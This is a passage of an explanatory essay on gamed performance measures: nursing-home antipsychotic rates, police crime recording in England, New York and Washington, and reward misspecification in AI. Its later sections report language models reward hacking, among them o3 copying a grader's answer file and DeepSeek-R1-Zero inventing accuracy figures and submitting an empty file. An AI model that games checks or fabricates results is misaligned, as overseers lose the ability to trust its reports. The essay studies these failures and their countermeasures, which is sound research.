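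Changing the formula affects every home at once, while an audit reaches only one. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) describes a new version of the measure that uses claims as well as the homes' assessments. It counts a resident if a pharmacy dispensed an antipsychotic for her at any time in the quarter while she lived in the home, and it excludes her for schizophrenia only if claims support the diagnosis. In the example above, the new measure would count the 20 relabelled residents again, and the home's rate would return to 26.3 per cent.

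CMS calculated that the national rate would rise from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent under the new measure. It postponed the change from October 2025 to January 2026, and its *Updated Five-Star Rating Preview Reports* (2026) gave a publication date of around 5 February. Connole reports that the published average then rose from 14.5 to 16.7 per cent.

In the first version, CMS mistakenly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and it scheduled a correction for the end of April. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide* reports that CMS found little effect on scores. In June, AHCA (2026), a trade association, still described the new measure as in use in a guide for its members.

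Nursing homes have some fair complaints about the long-stay antipsychotic measure. Provider magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* gives the example of a resident with dementia who goes into hospital in an emergency and comes back with an antipsychotic on her list of medicines. If the pharmacy fills the prescription before staff can cancel it, she counts against the home even though she never takes a dose there. The measure also does not account for attempts to reduce a resident's dose.

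The claims check also does not rule out false diagnoses. It stops staff from typing one into an assessment, which was the easiest method, but a doctor willing to sign a false diagnosis may also be willing to put it on a claim. Some medical directors in the 2026 report had signed such diagnoses, one without seeing the resident. HHS OIG therefore wants CMS to watch for homes that often "correct" old assessments, and for similar patterns among homes with the same owner.

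### How much of the fall was real

Even so, the new figures suggest that most of the official improvement happened. The drop from 23.9 per cent in 2011 to 16.98 per cent under the new measure is a fall of 29 per cent, instead of the official 41. The old measure presumably missed some residents in 2011 too, which would make the true fall larger. But the new measure leaves out hospice patients, and if many of them take antipsychotics, the true fall was smaller than it looks.

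HHS OIG's pharmacy figures are a useful check because they don't use diagnoses, so relabelling can't affect them. They fell from 31 to 22 per cent between 2011 and 2019, also a relative fall of 29 per cent.

The number of suspicious diagnoses also suggests that gaming explains only part of the national fall. In 2018, 20,889 residents had both an unsupported schizophrenia diagnosis and an antipsychotic prescription. The country had about 1.08 million long-stay residents aged 65 or over, so hiding all 20,889 would have lowered the national rate by roughly 2 percentage points, compared with an official fall of nearly 10. False diagnoses that also appeared in the claims would add to this. Gaming seems to have been extreme in some homes but modest nationally, so the ratings could still mislead a family choosing a home.

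### Residents who benefit from the drugs

CMS has never aimed for a rate of zero, because some residents need antipsychotics. The Spokesman-Review's *Nursing homes falsely label patients schizophrenic to sedate them, OIG says* notes that caregivers and families regularly turn to the drugs when a patient is violent and puts people in danger. Trial evidence supports continuing treatment in people who have responded well. In 2012 Davangere Devanand and colleagues reported on patients with Alzheimer's disease whose psychosis or agitation had improved on the antipsychotic risperidone. Over the next 16 weeks, 60 per cent of those switched to a placebo relapsed, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on risperidone.

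A home under pressure to cut its rate could take such people off a drug that was helping them, or avoid admitting them. A consultant quoted by Connole worries that struggling homes will discourage prescribing, and that homes with many dementia patients will look worse than they are. CMS's scoring may add to this pressure, because CMS set the bands for the new measure so that a tenth of homes fell into each. Some homes therefore had to be in the bottom band, however carefully they prescribed.

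One safer way to reduce antipsychotic use is person-centred care, in which staff learn about each resident's history and what upsets her, and adapt their routines to suit. Jane Fossey and colleagues tested this approach in 12 British nursing homes, training and supporting staff in half of them. After a year, 23 per cent of residents in those homes were taking antipsychotics, compared with 42 per cent in the others, and levels of agitation and disruptive behaviour did not differ significantly.

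Withdrawing the drugs without changing the care can make residents' symptoms worse. In a 2016 trial in 16 British care homes, Ballard and colleagues had doctors review antipsychotic prescriptions in some homes, and in some of these they also arranged more social activity for residents. The reviews halved antipsychotic use. In homes with reviews but no added social activity, symptoms such as agitation became worse than in homes with neither. In homes with both, symptoms did not worsen and fewer residents died. Both approaches would score the same on the American measure, since it only counts drug use.

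## Recorded crime as a measure of public order

Recorded crime is the number of offences that the police enter in their files. Governments, newspapers and house buyers treat it as a sign of how safe a place is and how law-abiding its people are. A police force can lower its crime rate by changing what it writes down about an offence, just as nursing homes lowered their antipsychotic rates by changing residents' diagnoses.

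There is good reason to do so. If burglars stop breaking into houses, fewer householders call the police and the count falls. The police have to keep these records anyway, so the count is cheap and available for every street. But a victim must notice an offence and report it, and an officer must accept that it happened and write it up, before it appears in the figures. Roughly,

recorded crime = offences × share reported × share recorded

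Suppose a town has 1,000 robberies a year, victims report 60 per cent of them and officers record 90 per cent of those reports. The published figure is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 540. If officers start recording only 81 per cent, the figure drops to 486. Robbery appears to have fallen by a tenth, although the number of robberies has not changed.

Actual crime can also fall without people being better off. A curfew prevents street robberies by keeping everyone at home. Police who search every young man on a street corner may deter some from carrying knives and others from going out. In Magnasanti, police coverage prevented riots no matter how badly the Sims lived.

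The officers who write crime reports often work for commanders whose careers depend on the number of crimes recorded. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) cites research that has consistently found that this arrangement gives people an incentive to influence the numbers.

### Auditing the police in England and Wales

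The police inspectorate for England and Wales, then called HMIC, checked whether the 43 police forces had recorded a sample of 6,880 crimes reported to them. Its *Crime Recording* (2014) estimated that 19 per cent of reported crimes went unrecorded, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 26 per cent for sexual offences and 33 per cent for violence. The sample was large enough for a national estimate but too small to rank the forces.

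Police can also cancel a recorded crime if they find evidence that it never happened. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and judged 664 to be wrong, including more than 200 for rape. In over 800 cases they found no evidence that anyone had told the victim about the cancellation. A victim whose crime is missing from the records may lose both an investigation and help from the charity Victim Support, because the right to that help depends on a proper record.

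Inspectors found little downgrading. Officers had put 96 per cent of the recorded crimes in the right category, so the main problem was crimes that were never recorded.

It is less clear how much of this was due to targets. A parliamentary committee concluded in April 2014 that targets based on recorded crime gave police an incentive to misrecord it, and called the evidence incontrovertible. HMIC looked for hard evidence of dishonesty and found relatively little. Many officers alleged it in an online survey, but nobody came forward with proof. Some forces accepted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. HMIC, which admitted that it had once strongly promoted targets, mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. Ignorance could explain why so many crimes were missing from the records, since leaving a crime out takes no work.

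Police forces can correct under-recording quickly. HMIC found in 2013 that Kent Police had failed to record about one crime in ten, give or take five percentage points. By January 2014 the force had drawn up a plan and was recording crime much more accurately.

The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, then audited forces individually from 2016 to 2020 and made the audits part of its regular inspections from 2021. Jacques (2025), in *Improvements in how forces are recording crime, but too many left unrecorded*, reports that the share of crime recorded rose from 80.5 per cent in 2014 to 94.8 per cent in the latest assessment. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* also concluded that recording had become more accurate, though its review covered only nine forces.

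The remaining errors are concentrated in certain offences. The Independent's *Almost 300,000 crimes not recorded by police last year* (2025) gives a recording rate of only 51.9 per cent for the anti-social behaviour incidents inspectors examined. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime* singles out minor assaults, harassment, stalking and controlling behaviour. These offences often involve repeated acts by someone the victim knows, so an officer who treats each call as a separate quarrel may not recognise a crime.

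Better recording makes crime appear to rise. If people report the same number of crimes but the police record 94.8 per cent of them instead of 80.5, the total goes up by about 18 per cent. A chief constable whose job depended on a falling total would have a reason to resist better recording. In 2010 Britain's home secretary scrapped the national targets for reducing particular crimes, which probably made the later improvement in recording easier.

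### CompStat in New York

In 1994 the New York Police Department (NYPD) introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics." At regular meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders about crime in their areas, using maps and recent figures. The department had previously waited three to six months for its statistics. With the newer figures, commanders could respond to a run of burglaries while it was still happening. Many other American forces copied the system.

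Murders in New York fell from 1,561 in 1994 to 471 in 2009. According to an expert report filed in *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al*, some scholars give the police, and CompStat in particular, most of the credit, while others give them much less. Crime also fell in cities that didn't use CompStat. At least the fall in murders was real, because it is hard to hide a body or record a murder as a lesser offence.

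Records of other offences are easier to alter. John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers of the rank of captain and above, and nearly 500 replied. According to Morganteen (2013), the results, released in 2010, included dozens of complaints that pressure from above had led to widespread manipulation. The usual method was to record a serious crime as a less serious one. Respondents who had served under CompStat also reported more pressure to reduce crime figures, and less insistence on accuracy, than those who had retired before it. The survey is good evidence that officers felt this pressure, but it can't show how many reports they changed, and officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

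Adrian Schoolcraft, the serving officer who brought the Schoolcraft lawsuit, secretly recorded supervisors in his Brooklyn precinct telling officers to make more stops and discouraging them from taking some crime reports. In 2009, after he had complained, police took him from his home to a hospital, which held him in a psychiatric ward for six days. An internal investigation later confirmed that his precinct had failed to record crimes or had downgraded them.

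In 2011 New York Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the department's crime reporting. DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (Morganteen, 2013) reports that the committee found the department's audit programme "robust" and "professional" but concluded that misclassification "may have an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates."

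The committee did not estimate how often officers manipulated reports on purpose, but it found few controls on what happened before a report reached the computer, when an officer could refuse to write one or a supervisor could alter the paperwork. An audit of only the reports on file will miss a robbery that an officer talked the victim out of reporting.

### Street stops

NYPD commanders also used stops to show that their officers were working. Under American law, an officer may briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may pat them down if there is reason to think they are armed. Stops are easy to count, and their number is easy to raise because an officer can always stop one more person.

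The department's own figures show how steeply stops rose and fell.

| Year | Recorded stops | Murders |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 97,000 | 587 |
| 2011 | 686,000 | 515 |
| 2012 | 533,000 | 419 |
| 2013 | 192,000 | 335 |
| 2014 | 46,000 | 333 |
| 2015 | 23,000 | 352 |
| 2017 | 12,000 | 292 |

In August 2013 a federal judge, Shira Scheindlin, ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the police department's use of stops violated the constitution. She reviewed data on 4.4 million stops between 2004 and mid-2012. In more than 80 per cent of them, the person stopped was black or Hispanic. Police made an arrest in 6 per cent of the stops, issued a summons in another 6 per cent, and let the person go in the other 88 per cent. They frisked people in about half of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of the frisks. She also found that CompStat had put commanders under pressure to increase stops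 without enough regard for whether the stops were legal.

Between 2011 and 2014, recorded stops fell by 93 per cent and murders by 35 per cent. If the city had needed nearly 700,000 stops a year to hold murder down, murders should have risen sharply. This is strong evidence that stops on that scale were not essential, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, because the city was changing in other ways and the police were putting more effort into gangs. Murder might have fallen further if some of the stops had continued. The later stop figures may also be too low, since the court-appointed monitor found that officers were not documenting some stops.

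Studies that compare small areas within the city can separate these influences better. In 2016 David Weisburd and colleagues found that stops modestly reduced crime in the places where police made them. The same year, John MacDonald, Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller studied zones where the department had sent large numbers of new officers. Crime fell slightly there, but the only extra stops associated with the fall were those based on probable cause, a stricter standard than reasonable suspicion. If that finding is right, police could have kept most of the benefit with far fewer stops.

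### The disputed figures in Washington, DC

Washington, DC's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002. In August 2025 President Trump accused the city of publishing fake crime figures, declared a crime emergency and sent in federal officers and the National Guard. The police department had already suspended a district commander accused of changing crime records. Axios' *Trump allegation that D.C. faked crime data spurs Justice Department probe* (2025) notes that the Justice Department had itself reported in January that the city's crime had reached a 30-year low in 2024.

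Jeanine Pirro, the city's federal prosecutor and an ally of Trump, announced the results of her investigation in December 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges* quotes her as saying her office had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She said officers had misclassified "a significant number" of reports, making crime look lower than it was, but that the conduct was not criminal. She did not dispute that crime had fallen, according to FOX 5 DC's *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*.

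The most serious allegations against the police chief, Pamela Smith, came from Republican staff in Congress. In the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), they accused her of pressing commanders to lower the published figures by any means necessary. They relied on interviews with eight unnamed commanders. One said he had classed a shooting in which nobody was hit as assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the public daily crime report. He said his superiors told him to call it endangerment with a firearm, which doesn't appear there.

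This is first-hand testimony about one instruction, but it does not show how common such instructions were. Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* (2025) that crime had fallen significantly since 2023. Both claims could be true. Smith, who resigned in December 2025, has denied any wrongdoing.

The department's own investigators examined individual cases more closely in a 554-page report, finished in the spring of 2026, which the department has not released but journalists have read. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one captain admitted that pressure at briefings had led him to downgrade crimes improperly. The investigators said he had changed 360 thefts to "taking property without right," an offence left out of the daily report. They also found that the suspended commander had reclassified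 157 offences, he says for accuracy. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, the investigators criticised how Smith treated her staff but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

Lybrand (2026), in *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*, reports that thirteen officers faced possible dismissal. Their disciplinary proceedings were still under way in late July, so the accusations they dispute remain unproven.

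The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the police department's controls between 2015 and 2025. Around 2013 the department had closed, and never replaced, an independent unit that checked whether each classification matched the officer's account. Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it, and nobody routinely reviewed the log of changes. These weaknesses would have made manipulation easy to hide, but the inspector general did not examine individuals' conduct or test whether past figures were accurate.

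The department agreed to set up a unit to check reports. It refused to have the unit compare them with emergency calls, arguing that call handlers don't classify crimes under the city's legal code and often have only a brief description. The inspector general asked it to reconsider, because such a comparison can reveal crimes that nobody recorded. In August 2025, for example, a supervisor who thought three calls were about the same event told a dispatcher to log them under one number. The calls were about three separate burglaries, and staff corrected the record only because the dispatcher had questioned the instruction.

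Homicides offer a partial check on the trend. Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* gives 274 in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 128 in 2025, a fall of 53 per cent in two years. Washington almost certainly became less deadly, but the homicide figures don't show how much robbery or assault fell. The Washington Times reported in May 2026 that killings were down a further 36 per cent that year, while assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37 per cent. Non-fatal violence may have risen, or officers under scrutiny may have stopped downgrading those assaults.

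### Asking the victims

Victim surveys measure crime without using police records. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began in 1982 as the British Crime Survey, ask tens of thousands of people a year what crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months, whether or not they told the police. The United States has run a similar National Crime Victimization Survey since 1973. Police don't choose the households or collect the answers, so they can't lower the result by not recording a crime.

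If recorded crime falls much faster than crime in the survey, either victims are reporting less or police are recording less of what they hear. In early 2013, before HMIC's audit, statisticians at the UK's Office for National Statistics compared the types of crime that both sources cover and found that the police figures had fallen about twice as fast over five years. After the audit, police-recorded violence more than doubled between 2014 and 2020, but the survey showed no similar rise. The statisticians attributed much of the increase to better recording.

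Surveys also miss some crimes. They can't interview murder victims, so death certificates are a better check on homicide. Surveys usually leave out people in prisons, care homes or on the street, and the people they do interview may forget incidents or prefer not to mention them. For many years the English survey counted no more than five incidents in a series of similar crimes against the same person, which understated domestic violence. National samples also include too few people from most cities to give reliable yearly figures for each one, so the American survey could not have settled the argument over Washington.

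A victim survey would not have counted New York's street stops as harm either, because it covers crimes, not police searches. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks about searches in a separate Police-Public Contact Survey, including whether officers used force and whether people thought the officers had behaved properly. That survey runs only every few years, and its sample is too small to describe a single precinct.

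## Simulated traffic and epidemic policies with the wrong reward

In the game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course but earn points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training a program to maximise these points, on the assumption that a high score would mean a good race. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. This behaviour has become the standard early example of specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) attributes it to reward shaping, in which designers give a program small intermediate rewards to help it learn. The rewards for hitting targets made circling a better strategy than finishing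 the race.

Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing, but measures of public policy are harder to check because nobody knows exactly how many robberies a city has or how well its people live. In a simulator, however, researchers can write down both the proxy and the true objective, train a program on the first and score it on the second. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient and an Atari game.

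### Nine wrong rewards

In the traffic simulator, the program drives a few of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In the epidemic simulator, it sets the level of COVID-19 restrictions for a population based on Austin, Texas. In a third simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

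Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks, with three kinds of error. A *misweighted* proxy might set too small a penalty for the hard acceleration that wastes fuel. An *ontological* error means using a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. A *scope* error means measuring too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

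They then varied how capable the program was, mainly by changing the size of its neural network. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, depending on the task. Larger networks aren't always more capable, so the researchers also tried training the program for longer, letting it control a car's acceleration more finely, and testing more of the population for infection to give it better information.

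### Cars held at the on-ramp

One of the traffic tasks takes place where a ramp joins a highway. The program receives the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them, and sets how hard each of its cars accelerates or brakes. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all the cars.

Programs with small networks merged onto the highway, slowing the other drivers slightly. Programs with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed went up. Average journey time also went up, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

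A made-up example shows how average speed and average journey time can both rise. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, each with 20 kilometres to go. If the two merge, everyone drives at 80 km/h and arrives in 15 minutes. If they wait, the other 18 drive at 100 km/h and arrive in 12 minutes, and the average speed of all 20 cars is 90 km/h. But if the two wait for an hour, the average journey takes at least (18 × 12 + 2 × 60) / 20 = 16.8 minutes.

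Average speed and journey time differ as measures because speed can't fall below zero, whereas a journey can last indefinitely. Once a car has stopped, keeping it there for another hour doesn't lower the current average speed any further, but it adds an hour to its passengers' journey.

The higher speed is real, as are the full high-rise blocks in Earle's simulated cities, so someone has to measure journey times or notice the queue to detect the problem.

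### Restrictions before anyone looks ill

Every simulated day, the epidemic program receives test results, but not the true number of infections. It can then raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, out of five levels. The true reward covers public health, the economy and political cost, but one of the proxies leaves out political cost.

Under this proxy, programs with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than programs with smaller ones. Acting early kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the restrictions were strict when the public could see few signs of infection, which might provoke unrest.

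That verdict depends on how much political cost should count. In its version of the task, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives political cost and infections a weight of 10 each, and the severity of restrictions a weight of only 0.1. Someone who thinks people would gladly accept early restrictions in return for fewer deaths could use a smaller political weight and call the same policy good government. But restrictions slow a disease only if people follow them, so a government that ignores public resentment may also lose some of the health benefit.

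The diabetes task raises the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues took the perspective of a patient who is short of money, so their true reward measured the expected cost of treatment and their proxy measured the risk to health. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more overall, even after subtracting $1,350 for each emergency visit avoided.

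In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator but reversed the roles, treating the patient's health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as part of the proxy. A simulator can measure precisely how far a proxy departs from an objective, but someone still has to choose the objective, which may itself be a proxy, as journey time is for commuters' welfare.

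### Sudden drops in true reward

The table shows what happened under each of the nine proxies in Pan and colleagues' study, mostly as the networks grew.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
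| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for illness | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the nine cases, true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. The drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, happened because the program switched to a different strategy, such as stopping on the ramp instead of merging. A planner who tested only smaller networks and extended the trend would have had little warning.

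The proxy reward may not show that outcomes are getting worse, either. When the researchers let the traffic program control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same while its true reward fell. More testing in the epidemic task had a similar but weaker effect.

More capable programs sometimes did better on the true reward as well. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the program for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Programs with larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, which also earned them more points. A few found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The researchers designed all nine proxies to be faulty, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail in general.

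Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies (the rules by which a program chooses its actions) without using the true reward. Their several detectors compared a new policy's choices with those of a policy that people had checked and found acceptable. On the epidemic task, the best detector gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the same detector, the figure was only 57 per cent on the traffic task that measured speed near the merge. For another detector, it was 45 per cent on the epidemic task, slightly worse than guessing. The test was also easier than real monitoring would be, because one of the researchers had labelled the policies by hand and left out the ambiguous ones.

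### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

A proxy can fail even when it correlates with the true objective. Pan and colleagues ran each trained program 30 times and compared the two rewards. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even where the program was gaming the proxy. The exception was average speed at the merge, where it was negative. A positive correlation means that a program's better runs by one measure tend to be its better runs by the other. All of those runs may still earn less true reward than a less capable program would have.

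Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a definition of reward hacking. They start with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a program trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

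The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as a reward for making journeys longer. A program given that reward would do badly by the true objective, but it wouldn't have gamed a reasonable measure. A result counts as hacking only if it is also worse than that of the base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, because the designer would then have done better not to use the program.

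Average speed passes the first test, since journeys are shorter when human drivers move faster. But human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the two rewards could disagree completely in such cases and still correlate well overall. Searching for high average speed favours exactly these cases, which makes this an example of extremal Goodhart. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in language models, which under strong optimisation start to produce kinds of answer that were rare in the data used to build the proxy.

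### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

If proxies fail in unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to penalise a program for going there. To do this, Laidlaw and colleagues use a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action in it, giving less weight to later steps. They compare the new policy with the base policy using a quantity called the chi-squared divergence:

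χ² = average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1

The average is over the situations and actions that occur under the new policy. If the two policies behave identically, every ratio is 1 and χ² is zero. If the new policy often does something that was rare before, χ² becomes large. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the relevant reward. The part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward can mislead the program only to the extent that the program changes what happens, so the possible error grows with χ².

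Suppose ramps are blocked 1 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic, r is 0.5, and a new policy blocks them half the time but changes nothing else. Then χ² is 0.5 × (0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.01) − 1, or about 24.3, and the amount to subtract is √(0.75 × 24.3), or about 4.3. The proxy would have to rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the true reward. For a policy that blocks ramps 2 per cent of the time, the amount to subtract is only about 0.09.

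Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the program on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker, and none is needed when the correlation is perfect. A program can always avoid the penalty by copying the base policy, so the formula provides a way to avoid reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the program will improve on that policy.

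Penalising only unusual actions is simpler than also penalising unusual situations, and chatbot developers commonly do this. But small changes in action can add up. In the diabetes simulator, a program that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy each time kept its actions close to that policy's, while the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Including the situations reached in the penalty makes this drift detectable.

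The table shows the true reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and epidemic tasks, where numbers closer to zero are better. For the trained programs, each figure is the median of five training runs.

| How the policy was produced | Traffic | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 |
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.29 |
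| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty on occupancy | −1,150 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 |

Training on the proxy alone made traffic about 25 times worse than ordinary driving by this measure. With the occupancy penalty, the program closed 84 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a program trained on the true reward. In the epidemic task it closed only 11 per cent, or 21 per cent with the best variant of the penalty. The penalty prevented disastrous results in both tasks, but it gave the program no information about the political cost that the proxy left out.

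These results also somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer couldn't choose the strength this way, since the designer can't measure the true reward. They also found that programs trained with the penalty still entered some situations that the base policy never reached. The software uses a second neural network to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is, and that network had received too little training. When it was trained more thoroughly, the programs entered these situations much less often.

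Liu and colleagues' own method trains the program to do as well as possible under the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. Their programs did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' under these worst-case rewards, and remained competitive under the true reward. Someone still has to choose the correlation, and a lower one makes the program more cautious. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the epidemic by looking for the best worst-case results, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the right value.

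Penalising departures from the base policy is only sensible if that policy is fairly good, because the penalty tends to preserve bad practice too. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the proxy instead. They train a program on the proxy, then show a judge pairs of runs, one from the program and one from a reference policy that may itself be poor, and the judge picks the better run in each pair. The software uses these choices to learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the proxy had overrated, and the process repeats.

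On Pan and colleagues' tasks, this method performed at least as well as learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons to reach a good policy. But a formula generated the noisy preferences used in these experiments. In a real epidemic, people would compare the policies, and they would have to notice the public's resentment before they could penalise it.

### Exploit rates in language models

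Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as developers put more resources into training, unless they also took countermeasures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has since measured similar behaviour in 13 language models that can run programs and edit files. The models were given tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and making software run faster, each with an honest solution and opportunities to cheat.

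In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found a file of answers meant for the grading software and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the program that would check its submission, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file instead of the model.

The share of runs in which Thaman saw an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. The true rate for the two Claude models could be as high as 1.3 per cent. Harder versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work. On these, the Claude models' rates rose to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, and R1-Zero's to 22.3 per cent. Companies have since released newer models.

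Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of only 0.6 per cent. The two models have the same design and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on examples to imitate, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning, the method that trained the boat and the traffic programs. The difference in rates is too large to be due to chance, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to reinforcement learning.

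*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models with later versions that developers had trained from them, using reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Each later version exploited its instructions more often than the earlier model, by 32 to 170 per cent. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, which may account for part of the increase.

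Five of their eight test settings did not involve programming, and some resemble the cases of nursing homes and police forces. A customer-service model was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. A sales model that was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter could reach it only by recording an invalid sale. Reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate by 43 per cent on average in the non-programming settings, compared with 301 per cent in the programming ones.

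An explicit instruction not to cheat brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but helped less in the programming ones. The person writing such an instruction also has to know the exploit in advance.

Neither study asked a model to manage traffic or an epidemic, so 13.9 per cent is not the chance that a model managing a highway would block the ramps. A model's rate in one kind of test is also a poor guide to its rate in another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid shortcuts in text-based games and found that 12 models took them at average rates from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent. GPT-5.4, one of the 12, never opened a file containing the solution but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28 per cent of its trials.

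The consequences also differ. In Thaman's tests, a model that cheats in one run may do the next honestly, and each run affects only one piece of work. A city that adopts a traffic program applies that program's strategy to every driver on the road. If the strategy is to hold cars on the ramp, the program may do so whenever similar conditions arise.

The tests are more informative about when exploits become common. Models cheat more when honest work is harder, and those trained with more reinforcement learning tend to cheat more. A public policy with several conflicting aims is hard to get right, so designers have some reason to expect exploits there, though the tests don't show how common they would be.

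Thaman's most successful countermeasure would be hard to apply to public policy. Locking away the grader's files and tightening its checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss of successful work. Many of the exploits involved false records or stolen answers, and the grader could compute the correct answer independently. A city could protect its speed sensors just as carefully and still have cars stuck on the ramp, because the rise in average speed would be real.

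## Chatbots trained on user approval

A chatbot scored by its users may be able to make them like answers that serve them poorly, because what it says affects how they rate it. A traffic program, by contrast, can raise the average speed by holding cars on a ramp, but it can't make the drivers enjoy the wait.

Companies can see whether users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, what they click on and whether they come back. These signals are reasonable evidence that a chatbot is useful, since dissatisfied users can complain or switch to a rival. User approval becomes a training target when developers adjust the chatbot to produce more of the answers that users approve of. In the older method, developers pay people to compare answers and train a second program, called a preference model, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Users' ratings,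 by contrast, cost companies nothing and also show what each kind of user likes.

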